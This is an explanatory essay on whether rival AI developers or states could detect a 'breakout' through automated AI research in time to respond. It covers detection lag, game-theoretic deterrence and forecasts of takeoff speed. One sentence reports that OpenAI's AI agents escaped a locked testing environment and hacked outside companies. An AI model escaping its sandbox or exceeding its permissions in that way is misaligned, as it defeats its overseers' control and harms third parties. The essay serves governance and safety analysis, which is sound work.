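# Can rivals detect an AI breakout in time? Detection lag and the speed of automated AI research in conditional commitments

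## What is a conditional commitment, and why does timing matter to it?

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), a conditional commitment is a promise to slow, stop or resume AI development depending on what rivals do. The heads of several leading AI companies now favour a slower pace, but none wants to slow down alone, and states face the same problem. A conditional promise is the obvious solution, but it depends on its maker finding out what rivals are really doing, which takes time.

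Suppose two developers, A and B, agree in January to slow down. Neither will use its newest model to build a stronger one until outside testers have examined it. On March 1, B secretly breaks the agreement. It uses its newest model to write code and run experiments for the next one, on computers it already owns, and keeps selling the same product. By May, this work has produced a successor that does AI research better and faster, and B uses it the same way. A, which is still keeping the agreement, has to learn of the breach, become convinced that the report is true, decide what to do and start responding before B is so far ahead that the response no longer matters.

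B's conduct is a *breakout*, in which a developer or state breaches a shared limit and pulls ahead of its rivals by using AI to speed up its own AI research. Breakouts are driven by *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. Some writers reserve that term for the end point, at which an AI system designs and develops its successor without human help. A breakout does not require full automation, since B may pull ahead fast enough if AI does most of the research while people still choose its direction.

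Three lengths of time decide whether A's promise was a sensible one. The *breakout window* runs from the start of the breakout until rivals can no longer usefully respond. The *detection lag* runs from the same start until a rival has evidence it is willing to act on. The *response lag* runs from that evidence until the rival's answer takes effect. The basic test is

detection lag + response lag < breakout window.

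Suppose B's window is six months, from March 1 to September 1. A hears rumours in May, has proof it will act on by July 1, and then needs three months to bring its research back to full strength. That puts A at full strength seven months after the window opened, a month too late. If A had acted on the rumours in May, it would have been in time, but it would have abandoned the agreement without proof. If the rumours were false, A would have been the first to break the limit. This is why the detection lag ends only when there is evidence that somebody will act on, which may come long after the first hint.

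Automated research shortens the window but does not by itself shorten the lags, because auditors, boards and ministers do not speed up along with B's models. The *speed-up factor* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than on an earlier trend, so a factor of 2 means two years of progress at the old rate in one year. If a lead of one year's progress at the old rate were decisive, and A stood still, B would need six months at a factor of 2, three months at a factor of 4 and one month at a factor of 12. The one-year threshold is only an assumption, and the factor would be unlikely to stay constant in a real breakout, since each new model can speed up work on the next.

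### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI made an early conditional commitment in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. According to index.vn, OpenAI's 2026 principles omit this promise.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a broader offer in its essay *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026. It wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. If systems existed that let developers check on one another, Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause, provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to the essay, several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same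 conditions, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. The systems would also have to prevent a bad actor from using the slowdown to jump ahead in secret, which would be a breakout.

Anthropic acknowledges that this is difficult. It compares the problem to arms control, where the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles shows that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology. But a training run (the long computation that produces a model) is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and its inputs have many innocent uses. Whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead. Anthropic also says that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it leaves all of these open.

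The wording "we expect that we would" falls short of a promise. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes it as a vague willingness to take part and points out that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days earlier. It adds that developers now update frontier models every few months or weeks, so the technology could pass through several generations while negotiators were still drafting an agreement. OpenAI, by contrast, said the same week that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, that even leaving China aside, there was no chance of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never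 agree to one.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support joint work with other countries on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories a day after publication, and the number later reached 1,386, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

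The statement calls for the means by which a commitment to slow down could work, but it does not commit anyone to slowing down. By contrast, the best-known earlier appeal, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, called on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. It drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused. The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead attributes this to each company's lack of assurance that the others would follow.

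In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives ongoing, employee-like access to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who check that it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
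3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that this is possible and with due regard to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei regards that step as the key to verifying any promise about pace. The other two steps depend on what rivals do. Under the pacing he describes, companies would keep training models rather than halt, but would take adequate time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm it. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

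Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours one Saturday. Elon Musk was among those who called for it, which contradicts part of Giansiracusa's forecast, though calling for a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. On this reading, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

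At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went a little further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic adopted a short waiting period before it uses a new frontier model in AI research. Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

### Stopping if others stop, resuming if others cheat

"We will slow down if they do" can mean two different promises, and they call for different evidence.

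In the first, A keeps working until it has seen B stop. A must confirm that no forbidden research is happening at any of B's sites, or at those of any other developer near the frontier. It can hardly do this from outside, so B has to give access to its sites and show what its computers are doing. B has a reason to do so, since A will not slow down otherwise. If the proof comes late, the race continues in the meantime. That may be bad for the world, but the delay does not make A fall behind B.

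In the second case, A has already slowed down and promises to resume if B cheats. A must observe an event, and a single reliable sign may be enough, such as an internal message or a training run where there should be none. In that respect the task is easier, and Anthropic draws a similar distinction when it calls detectability a lower standard than verifiability. But B chooses when to cheat and has a strong reason to hide it. Once B cheats, A falls further behind each week until it has proof.

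The timing test applies to this second promise. It still applies to a company that makes only the first, because once B stops and A follows, A needs to know whether B has stayed stopped. Anthropic's June offer takes the form of a promise to stop if others stop. But that condition would have to hold for as long as the pause lasted, and a company that noticed it no longer held would presumably start work again.

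A promise to resume can also depend on something less definite than a breach. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. It would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race no matter what, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The United States would therefore have to judge China's intentions, which a government can get wrong for years even with excellent information about the other side's data centers.

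### Companies under one government, and rival states

Who can obtain this evidence depends on whether anyone has authority over both parties. If A and B are both American companies, the US government can, given the necessary law, order an inspection, demand records and punish a false answer. A then does not have to detect a breakout by B on its own, and the government can respond to one by ordering B to stop, whereas A alone could only race to catch up.

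Without such a law, companies that agree to pause together risk breaking antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American antitrust law forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and that a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Courts ordinarily condemn such limits on output without asking whether there was a good reason for them, and a court that did ask might refuse to count safety as one. The risk varies with the design. A company that pauses on its own judgment, under public pressure, has little to fear, and an arrangement in which each company contracts separately with a common auditor is easier to defend than a formal pact. But notification, verification and penalties for defection, which would let A catch B in time, also help to prove an unlawful agreement. The form of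 promise that is safest in law therefore gives A the least chance of detecting a breakout. Felstead's cleanest remedy is a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy, but he does not expect one soon. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House on September 29 consists of voluntary commitments, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*.

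If A and B are the United States and China, no authority can order either of them to admit inspectors. Unless they agree to inspections, each government has to rely on what it can find out by itself, including through espionage. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) accordingly divides the available methods into bilateral and unilateral ones. The Fudan analysis adds that leading AI work is moving into classified settings, and cites May 2026 agreements under which eight technology firms supply AI to the US military's classified networks. Those agreements cover the use of models and reveal little about where models are trained, but they suggest how much each state would want to keep from the other's inspectors.

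The two settings are also connected. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that it may be good to start with domestic rules and extend them abroad later. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to learn from and less worth stealing. But in a later article, Lifland argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, American companies could monitor one another perfectly and still have to resume because of a project in another country, where US inspectors cannot go. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. But the hotline would rely on voluntary reports, and a government in the middle of a breakout would not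 report it.

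## How much delay can a promise to reciprocate survive?

A promise to resume can deter cheating even if A learns of the cheating late, provided the delay is short enough. In game theory, the standard way to find the longest delay that still deters B is to compare what B gains before A reacts with what B loses afterwards.

### A contest that never ends

Suppose A and B choose each week between restraint and racing, with no final week. While both hold back, B receives a payoff of c each week. If B cheats, it receives d each week until A reacts, where d is more than c. Once A resumes its own research, both race and B receives p each week, which is less than c. L is the number of weeks before A's retaliation takes effect, so it includes both the detection lag and the response lag. The discount factor D, a number between 0 and 1, is the value B places on a payoff next week as a fraction of the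 same payoff today.

If B keeps its word for good, its payoffs are worth c/(1 − D) in total. If it cheats, it collects d for L weeks and p ever after, which is worth

[d(1 − D^L) + pD^L]/(1 − D).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good for B when

D^L ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

The left-hand side is the weight B gives today to a payoff L weeks away. The right-hand side is B's weekly gain from cheating, divided by the drop in its weekly payoff when retaliation arrives.

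With c = 3, d = 5 and p = 1, the right-hand side is one half, so B is deterred as long as payoffs after the lag count for at least half as much as payoffs today. The lag can be up to about 34 weeks if D is 0.98 a week, but must be under 7 weeks if D is 0.90.

D can be low because B is impatient, but also because the contest may end before next week's payoff arrives. If there is a 2% chance each week that somebody wins outright, D is 0.98 even if B cares about next year as much as about today. Suppose this chance depends on the amount of AI progress rather than on calendar time. At a speed-up factor of 5, each week contains five weeks of former progress, so D falls to 0.98^5, or about 0.90, and the tolerable lag falls from 34 weeks to about 7. Faster progress therefore acts like heavier discounting, because the contest is more likely to end before the punishment begins. The equivalence is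 only rough, because elections and loan repayments follow the calendar however fast research goes, and faster progress would probably also raise d, the reward for cheating unnoticed.

### When retaliation can come too late

In the repeated game, A can always retaliate. B discounts a punishment that starts after three years, but it still harms B. In a breakout, however, A's response has to take effect within the window, W, so with a response lag of R, A needs its evidence by time W − R.

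Nobody can know in advance when the evidence will turn up. The simplest assumption is that A has the same chance of finding it in every week of the breach, with an average wait of m. The chance of an answer in time is then

q = 1 − exp(−(W − R)/m)

when W is longer than R, and zero otherwise. (Exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.) With m at six months and R at two, q is 81% for a window of twelve months and 15% for a window of three. The window is only four times shorter, but the time left for detection has shrunk from ten months to one. Estimates of W differ widely, so it is worth seeing how the chance changes with it, keeping R at two months:

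| Average time to detection | 12-month window | 6-month window | 3-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 81% | 49% | 15% |
| 3 months | 96% | 74% | 28% |
| 1 month | over 99% | 98% | 63% |

In a three-month window, monitors who take a month on average to detect a breakout would still be too late more than a third of the time. Preparing the response in advance helps as much as better monitoring. Cutting the response lag from two months to one raises A's chance of responding in time from 15% to 28%, the same gain as halving the average time to detection.

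Whether 81% is enough depends on the stakes. Let G be what B gains, compared with keeping the agreement, if A's answer comes too late, and F what B loses if the answer comes in time. Cheating does not pay if

q ≥ G/(G + F).

When the prize G equals the penalty F, a 50% chance of a timely response is enough to deter B. A prize ten times the penalty requires a 91% chance, and a prize a hundred times the penalty requires 99%. There are reasons to expect the prize to far exceed the penalty in AI. The people most worried about a breakout believe the winner could dominate everyone else, which would make G enormous. F may be modest, because if A merely resumes its research, B is back in the race it would have faced without an agreement, possibly with a head start.

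The two formulas together give the longest average detection time that still deters:

m ≤ (W − R)/ln(1 + G/F),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a prize ten times the penalty, a twelve-month window allows about four months and a three-month window about 13 days. For a prize a hundred times the penalty, the figures are about two months and just under a week. A tenfold larger prize thus roughly halves the time that A can afford, whereas the shorter window cuts it by a factor of ten. A government designing such an agreement could be quite wrong about the value of winning and still set sensible inspection rules, but a mistake about the window would ruin them.

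Assuming that the chance of evidence arriving is constant over time is convenient but probably wrong. If the evidence nearly always arrived around the six-month mark, rivals would almost always have it within a twelve-month window but almost never within a three-month one.

The window may also shrink while both sides keep the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers in which research on stronger models stops but the stock of AI chips keeps doubling every six months, so a country that breaks out later has more chips to use. In Gan's example, the weaker side starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheated at the outset, but only 5.74 months if it cheated after two years. After 18.9 months, the window falls below 6.89 months, and the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement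 is worth to one of the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones this point to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

These dates are illustrative because Gan assumes the payoffs and costs behind them. The mechanism is more believable than the numbers, and it implies that a pause with no limit on new chips becomes harder to police the longer it lasts. Gan also finds that closely matched rivals have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Companies under one government tend to be more closely matched than the United States and China are, so they would tend to have less time and need more monitoring, but a government can also inspect them far more easily.

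### From lag to lead

Delay can also be measured by how much progress B makes before A responds. If A has stopped and B works at k times the ordinary speed, B gains k months of ordinary progress for every month in which A does not respond. If A takes four months to detect the breakout and two more to respond, and k is 4, B gains 24 months of ordinary progress. If a lead of X months would be decisive and B started b months behind, A has (X + b)/k months to detect the breakout and respond, so a country or company with a large lead can tolerate slower detection.

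A partner that has only slowed down loses less to a breakout than one that has stopped. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that choose their own speed of development, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed. Companies that pace themselves move at g, the same speed as safety research. If one company can hide its internal models for a time L, it can run at full speed and get L(1 − g) ahead before its rival reacts. For a lag of six months and g of one third, that is four months of full-speed progress. A longer lag makes deviating more tempting, which Fudenberg and Koh take as an argument for openness about internal capabilities.

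Their model has a fixed top speed, so it leaves out AI accelerating its own development. If AI speeds up the breakout company's research by a factor of k, the lead becomes (k − g)L. For k = 4 and the same lag, the lead is 22 months, compared with 24 if the partner had stopped altogether. The pacing that Amodei prefers therefore gives a company hardly more protection against a fast breakout than a full pause would, although a company still training models can probably return to full speed sooner.

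Assuming a constant k is optimistic. If k starts at 2 and doubles every two months, then in six months B makes progress that would ordinarily take about 40 months, compared with 12 if k stays at 2. Nearly three quarters of that progress comes in the last three months. If A could stop the breakout after three months, B would have gained less than 11 months of ordinary progress.

### Late, missing and noisy reports

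So far we have assumed that A either has its evidence or does not. Real reports may arrive at different times for different parties, contain errors or never arrive. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) proves that delay by itself need not destroy cooperation. If every report arrives within K weeks, the players can treat their contest as K + 1 separate games played in rotation. For example, if K is three, weeks 1, 5 and 9 belong to one game, weeks 2, 6 and 10 to another, and so on. In each game the players respond only to earlier moves in that same game, which everyone has seen by then. Players who are patient enough can therefore sustain with late reports any outcome that patient players could sustain with immediate ones. The patience required depends on D^(K + 1), the same power of D as in the condition above. In the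 example with c = 3, d = 5 and p = 1, if retaliation came after 26 weeks, cooperation would require a weekly D of at least 0.974.

The result also holds if some reports go missing. With two players, cooperation remains possible if the reports that do arrive are almost always right and few are lost for good. If one player will probably never learn anything, the other has a strong incentive to take the short-term gain. For larger groups, Fudenberg and colleagues rely on players telling one another at once what they have seen, and a player who has seen nothing must be able to assume that somebody else probably has. Companies that report to a common auditor might meet that condition, but rival states might not if they guard their intelligence sources.

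These strategies wait until the slow reports are in, so that no one retaliates on partial information. In an endless game the only loss from waiting is some discounting, but in a breakout waiting uses up the time left to respond. A proof that holds for sufficiently patient players is therefore of little use to a company with three months to act.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that faster reporting can even harm cooperation. If partners observe each other perfectly, shortening the lag before they receive accumulated information helps cooperation just as lowering the interest rate does. If the observations are noisy and the interest rate is low, a shorter lag makes cooperation harder. Partners who judge each week's figures separately must sometimes punish bad luck, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished too. A longer record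 lets them distinguish cheating from bad luck more reliably.

The result holds when the interest rate is small, meaning that the future counts for almost as much as the present. A short breakout window makes the future count for much less, so the result does not justify slow audits of AI companies. It does count against A resuming at the first odd figure. Even with faster reporting, A would still have to choose between acting late and acting on a false alarm.

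### Monitoring that reveals too much

B could shorten the detection lag by letting A see more, but states often refuse such inspection, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why. In its model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. Each attempt to arm has some chance of succeeding, and if it has not yet succeeded, the watcher has some chance of spotting it. An agreement must meet two requirements. The watcher must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, which takes closer watching the faster a state can arm. But what the watcher learns must not give it such an advantage that it would rather attack or arm itself than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible when any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would also give the watcher that much of an advantage.

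Iraq after the Gulf War shows how this can end. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that hid the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam himself, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. By 1996 Iraq had no active programmes left, but it kept obstructing the inspections, and the US government took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because spies and journalists could see a battleship under construction. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military planes and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were.

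AI research looks more like the aircraft factory. The same chips serve customers and train new models, and an inspector who can tell what a training run is for may also learn how it works. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. They expect such a project to need enormous data centers that look different from civilian ones, and they suggest keeping training clusters apart from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would see few secrets. They concede that this would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. A breakout would also be hard to detect if a company automated research on computers it already owns, since there may be no new building to notice.

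A trusted third party could help if it saw everything and told the other side only whether the rules had been kept. Coe and Vaynman doubt that rival states would trust one, since American intelligence reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. Companies under one government can trust a third party more easily, because a court can punish an evaluator who passes trade secrets to a competitor. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has invited in are a version of such a third party.

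Coe and Vaynman also argue that if inspections gave away no secrets a rival could use, an agreement would always be possible, no matter how quickly one side could arm or how slowly the other could respond. This seems to contradict the timing test. With perfect monitoring, the watcher would learn of a breach at once and respond as quickly as it would have without an agreement, so the agreement would leave it no worse off. But this holds only if keeping the agreement has not weakened the watcher's ability to respond. A company that has paused for a year and moved its researchers and chips to other work starts further behind than if it had never paused, so its response lag matters even when detection is instant.

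### Where the models fit AI badly

Most of these models have two players, but the real contest involves a handful of companies and two leading states. A's main sanction against B for cheating is to resume its own research, but that also puts pressure on C, which kept its word. C may then resume too, so one breach could end the whole arrangement. There will also be too few past breaches to estimate m with any confidence, whereas a tax office can estimate from past cases how long it takes to catch an evader.

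The repeated-game model also relies on next week's contest being like this week's. Members of a price-fixing cartel can cheat a little, be punished, and learn how the others react. After a successful AI breakout, there may be no later rounds in which to punish anyone, and A and B would be testing each other's threats for the first time when the stakes were highest. B may also doubt that A would carry out its threat, because resuming a dangerous race puts A at risk as well. Gan has to assume that the injured country would consider recovering its position worth the extra risk.

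The payoffs are the weakest part, because nobody has measured the winner's advantage or the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a state's choice between racing and pausing depends on both, along with the capability gap and technological uncertainty. The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows how much the payoffs matter. When the risk of a disaster that would ruin both companies is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and at high risk, pacing is stable but racing isn't.

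Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that cheating isn't tempting at all, because a race to superintelligence would risk war, loss of control over the AI and the end of democratic government even in the winning country. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and holding back while the other races 0. Here d is smaller than c, so the condition for restraint holds at any lag. With these numbers, each side would break the agreement only if it saw less than a one-in-nine chance that the other was holding back, so slow and patchy monitoring could be enough to sustain the agreement.

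That comforting result depends on both sides seeing the danger. A company convinced that its own model is safe, or a government that thinks only its rival would lose control, sees a prize in what Katzke and Futerman consider a trap. In their example, the United States puts the risk of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%, and the chance that China will build one if the United States holds back at 20%. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. If it swapped the two estimates, it would hold back.

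## How quickly could automated AI research open a decisive lead?

How long the breakout window lasts depends on how fast AI improves once it does most AI research, and on how large a lead must be before rivals can't catch up. Researchers disagree about both, and their answers imply windows from a few weeks to several years.

### How AI research speeds itself up

A company with a fixed stock of chips could use some of them to run its newest model as a workforce of automated researchers, which would propose ideas, write code and test the results on the remaining chips. Some of the ideas would work, such as a better training method or a way to run the model with less computation. The company would build them into its next model, which would be a better researcher and need less computation to run. The same chips could then support more and better researchers, which would find the next improvements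 sooner.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on this software loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* because it is fast. New chips and data centers take years to make, but a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. If models reached expert level at today's running costs, Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

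That workforce would keep growing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group, estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the stock of chips for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would multiply AI's total research effort by 25 each year. It would grow a hundredfold in about 17 months, or in two years without new chips. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

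Companies have so far automated only part of their AI research. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

### When progress accelerates and when it fades

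A growing workforce does not guarantee accelerating progress, because good ideas become harder to find. Chipmakers, farmers and drug companies have all needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, weigh these two forces with a growth model from 1995 by the economist Charles Jones. Let S be software efficiency, so that doubling S halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, and let E be research effort. Then

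growth rate of S = constant × E^λ × S^(−β).

The exponent λ shows how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. β shows how quickly ideas become harder to find. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all of it, doubling S roughly doubles the number of automated researchers that the same chips can run. E then rises in step with S, and the formula becomes

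growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β).

The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time effort doubles. If r is greater than 1, progress accelerates, with each doubling of S taking less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if it is below 1, each doubling takes longer and the burst fades.

Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used past AI progress to estimate r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at such levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

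The timing varies a good deal within that range. Suppose λ is 1 and software efficiency is improving tenfold a year when AI takes over the research. The formula then gives a tenfold increase in pace after about 10 months if r is 1.9, 14 months if r is 1.5, and 28 months if r is 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues also collect a lower estimate of the present rate of improvement, 3.5-fold a year, which would lengthen these times to about 18, 26 and 52 months.

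Most of the lead comes late, as in the earlier example of a speed-up factor that keeps doubling. With r at 1.5 and a starting rate of tenfold a year, the first year's worth of progress takes about eight months, the next two years' worth takes less than six months, and the two years' worth after that takes about five weeks.

These figures leave out the jump in pace that automation itself would bring. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) mentions in passing that full automation would make progress much faster even if it never accelerated after that. Suppose automation immediately raised the speed-up factor to 6 and r were a little below 1. There would be no intelligence explosion, but B would still gain a year's progress in little more than two months. Most of the debate concerns whether r exceeds 1, but the size of that first jump matters more to a rival watching for a breakout.

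By Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate, AI does not yet boost AI research enough for progress to accelerate by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents appeared, the actual figure has been about 9%, though it has been rising. The difference compounds over many points. In a year when the best score rises by 15 points, productivity would grow 3.6-fold at 9% a point and eightfold at 15%.

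That estimate dates from September. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Davidson now thinks each gain in capability adds much more research labour than he used to. He is less sure that the extra labour will keep producing better models. He concludes that the evidence "could still go either way".

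### What could hold a breakout back

Faster coding may not speed up research by as much. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half choosing experiments and interpreting results, and both halves matter equally. If AI lets them write eight times as much code but helps with nothing else, a standard production function raises their output by a factor of 2.8, the square root of eight. They also need chips to test their ideas. If chips and labour matter equally and the number of chips stays the same, the rate of discovery rises by a factor of 1.7, the square root of 2.8. Some of the extra code may also be padding, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

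In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) runs much the same calculation backwards. Since growth in training compute also contributes to capability, doubling the overall pace of progress would require software to improve two to three times as fast. If chips and labour are equally important, that would take four to nine times as much research labour. Her best guess is about ten times, because the faster researchers work, the sooner they use up the easy ideas. She stresses that the figure is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about twelve times. The distinction between coding and research explains why an enormous increase in code did so little at first, but it is a weaker reason for calm now that the whole process has sped up.

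The dispute over computing power is harder to settle. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, is an attempt to measure how well research labour can replace chips for experiments. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a company with plenty of automated researchers could manage with few extra chips. When they accounted for frontier experiments needing more computing power as models grow, the two became strong complements, so more of one achieves little without more of the other. The data are not enough to determine which version is right.

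Much depends on how well results from small models predict what will work on large ones. They already do to some extent, and automated researchers might find better ways to extrapolate. Davidson adds that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled although its training compute was not growing any faster, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without extra chips. He finds it plausible, however, that a shortage of computing power would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

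Even with the speed-up factor capped at 5, B would make a year's progress in about ten weeks. A cap helps much more if only a very large lead is decisive, since making five years' progress would take B a year.

Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" that stall when AI improves one part of the process and leaves another untouched. If two necessary computations each take half the cost of training and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a similar result for research tasks that all depend on one another. AI must keep taking over tasks that only people could do before, because running more automated researchers on the same chips is not enough. Chan and colleagues, drawing on a model of both software and hardware research,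 reply that fast enough automation can overcome such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

Training a model takes time no matter how many researchers a company has. A large run can last three months or more, so a breakout that needed three in succession would be unlikely to take less than nine months. Companies can shorten that time by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less computation. But when the AI Futures Project added retraining time to its forecasting model for *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), very fast takeoffs became less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, gave a 25% chance that delays missing from the model would stretch the takeoff to at least six months.

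### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project tracks two milestones that matter for the window. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* matches the best human AI researchers, so a company would rather lay off all its human researchers than do without it. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* outperforms leading experts at virtually every mental task and could automate nearly all white-collar work.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the first milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Their methods give central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from their full model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's November finding. The latest comes from extending the trend in how much AI companies' staff say AI speeds up their work. They put the chance of reaching the second milestone before 2028 at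 35–65%, depending on the forecaster. They therefore think AI is about as likely as not to go from automating its own research to doing nearly all office work within months.

These forecasts change quickly. In August the boldest of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave the first milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model then gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration the group now infers for November. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had given a much later date. It also criticised the AI Futures Project's model because changing one parameter, which governs how fast AI masters longer tasks, could move the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. The group has since relied more on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

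In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown.

Past forecasts give little reason to assume a long window. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress. The fastest scenarios have erred the other way. *AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2025) depicted a takeoff in which AI went from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the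 takeoff would last about a year and a half. By November, however, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

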